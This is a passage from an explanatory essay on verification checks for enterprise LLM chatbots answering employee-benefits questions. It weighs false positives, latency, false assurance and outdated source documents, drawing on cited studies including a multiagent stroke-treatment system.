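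Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a statement can be proved correct and still leave the reader with a false belief. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Employees who have been here for a year are covered for physiotherapy." This follows from the three-month rule, so a solver would approve it. But someone who joined six months ago would probably conclude that they have to wait another six months. Chan and colleagues propose using language models to look for these misleading conclusions, since models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

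### Objections to the checks

A check can still be worth keeping as models improve, but a larger share of its flags will be false. If the error rate before checking fell from 10% to 2%, the check in the earlier example would stop 16 errors out of 1,000 answers and wrongly flag 49 good answers. That is about three good answers flagged for every error, whereas at 10% it flagged more errors than good answers. It would still reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, so it is worth keeping if releasing an error is worse than doing about three needless reviews. That is probably true for a question about surgery, but probably not for one about the company clinic's opening hours.

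A better model still has no record of a change the employer made to the plan last week, so retrieval and a test for missing information remain useful. A company also has to keep measuring its own error rate to tell whether it has fallen. The objection that better models make these checks unnecessary is strongest against a second language model that judges the first, because two very accurate models are likely to share the errors that remain. It is weak against a citation lookup, which costs little to run and is rarely wrong.

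These checks delay answers and block some of them. An and colleagues report that Automated Reasoning delays each answer it checks by an average of 5 to 15 seconds. Shoeibi and colleagues point out that human review doesn't scale to a whole enterprise. A company can reduce the delay by running the slow checks only on answers that promise or refuse cover. Blocking an answer may not be safe, because the employee may then ask a general chatbot without access to the booklet.

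*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for stroke patients that summarises the case, follows four diagnostic steps and then chooses from four fixed options. Compared with the same models working alone, this structure lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% of cases and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. Most of the errors remained, yet physicians chose the right treatment in 88.6% of cases with AI support and 73.1% without it. Withholding every doubtful answer could therefore have left some of those patients worse off.

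Checks can also create false assurance. An employee who sees "verified" next to an answer has little reason to open the booklet, even though about one in 44 answers released by the grounding check in the earlier example still contains an error. Showing which clause the system compared with which sentence would be more honest. Managers who review only flagged answers can also be misled, because all 20 missed errors are among the 875 answers that the system released. A random sample of 100 released answers would contain about two of these errors.

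The most serious objection is that a grounding check passes a faithful summary of a bad source. The links to stem cell clinics in the Simon Fraser study were an extreme case. In a company, the bad source is more likely to be last year's booklet. If that booklet listed no waiting period, the chatbot would tell the employee that physiotherapy is covered in November and cite a real clause. The grounding check, the citation lookup and a rule check built from the same booklet would all pass the answer.

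Shoeibi and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of documents and limiting how long each one stays valid. This would remove last year's benefits booklet from the search, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in the current one. Someone in the benefits department has to correct the booklet and update the rules to match.
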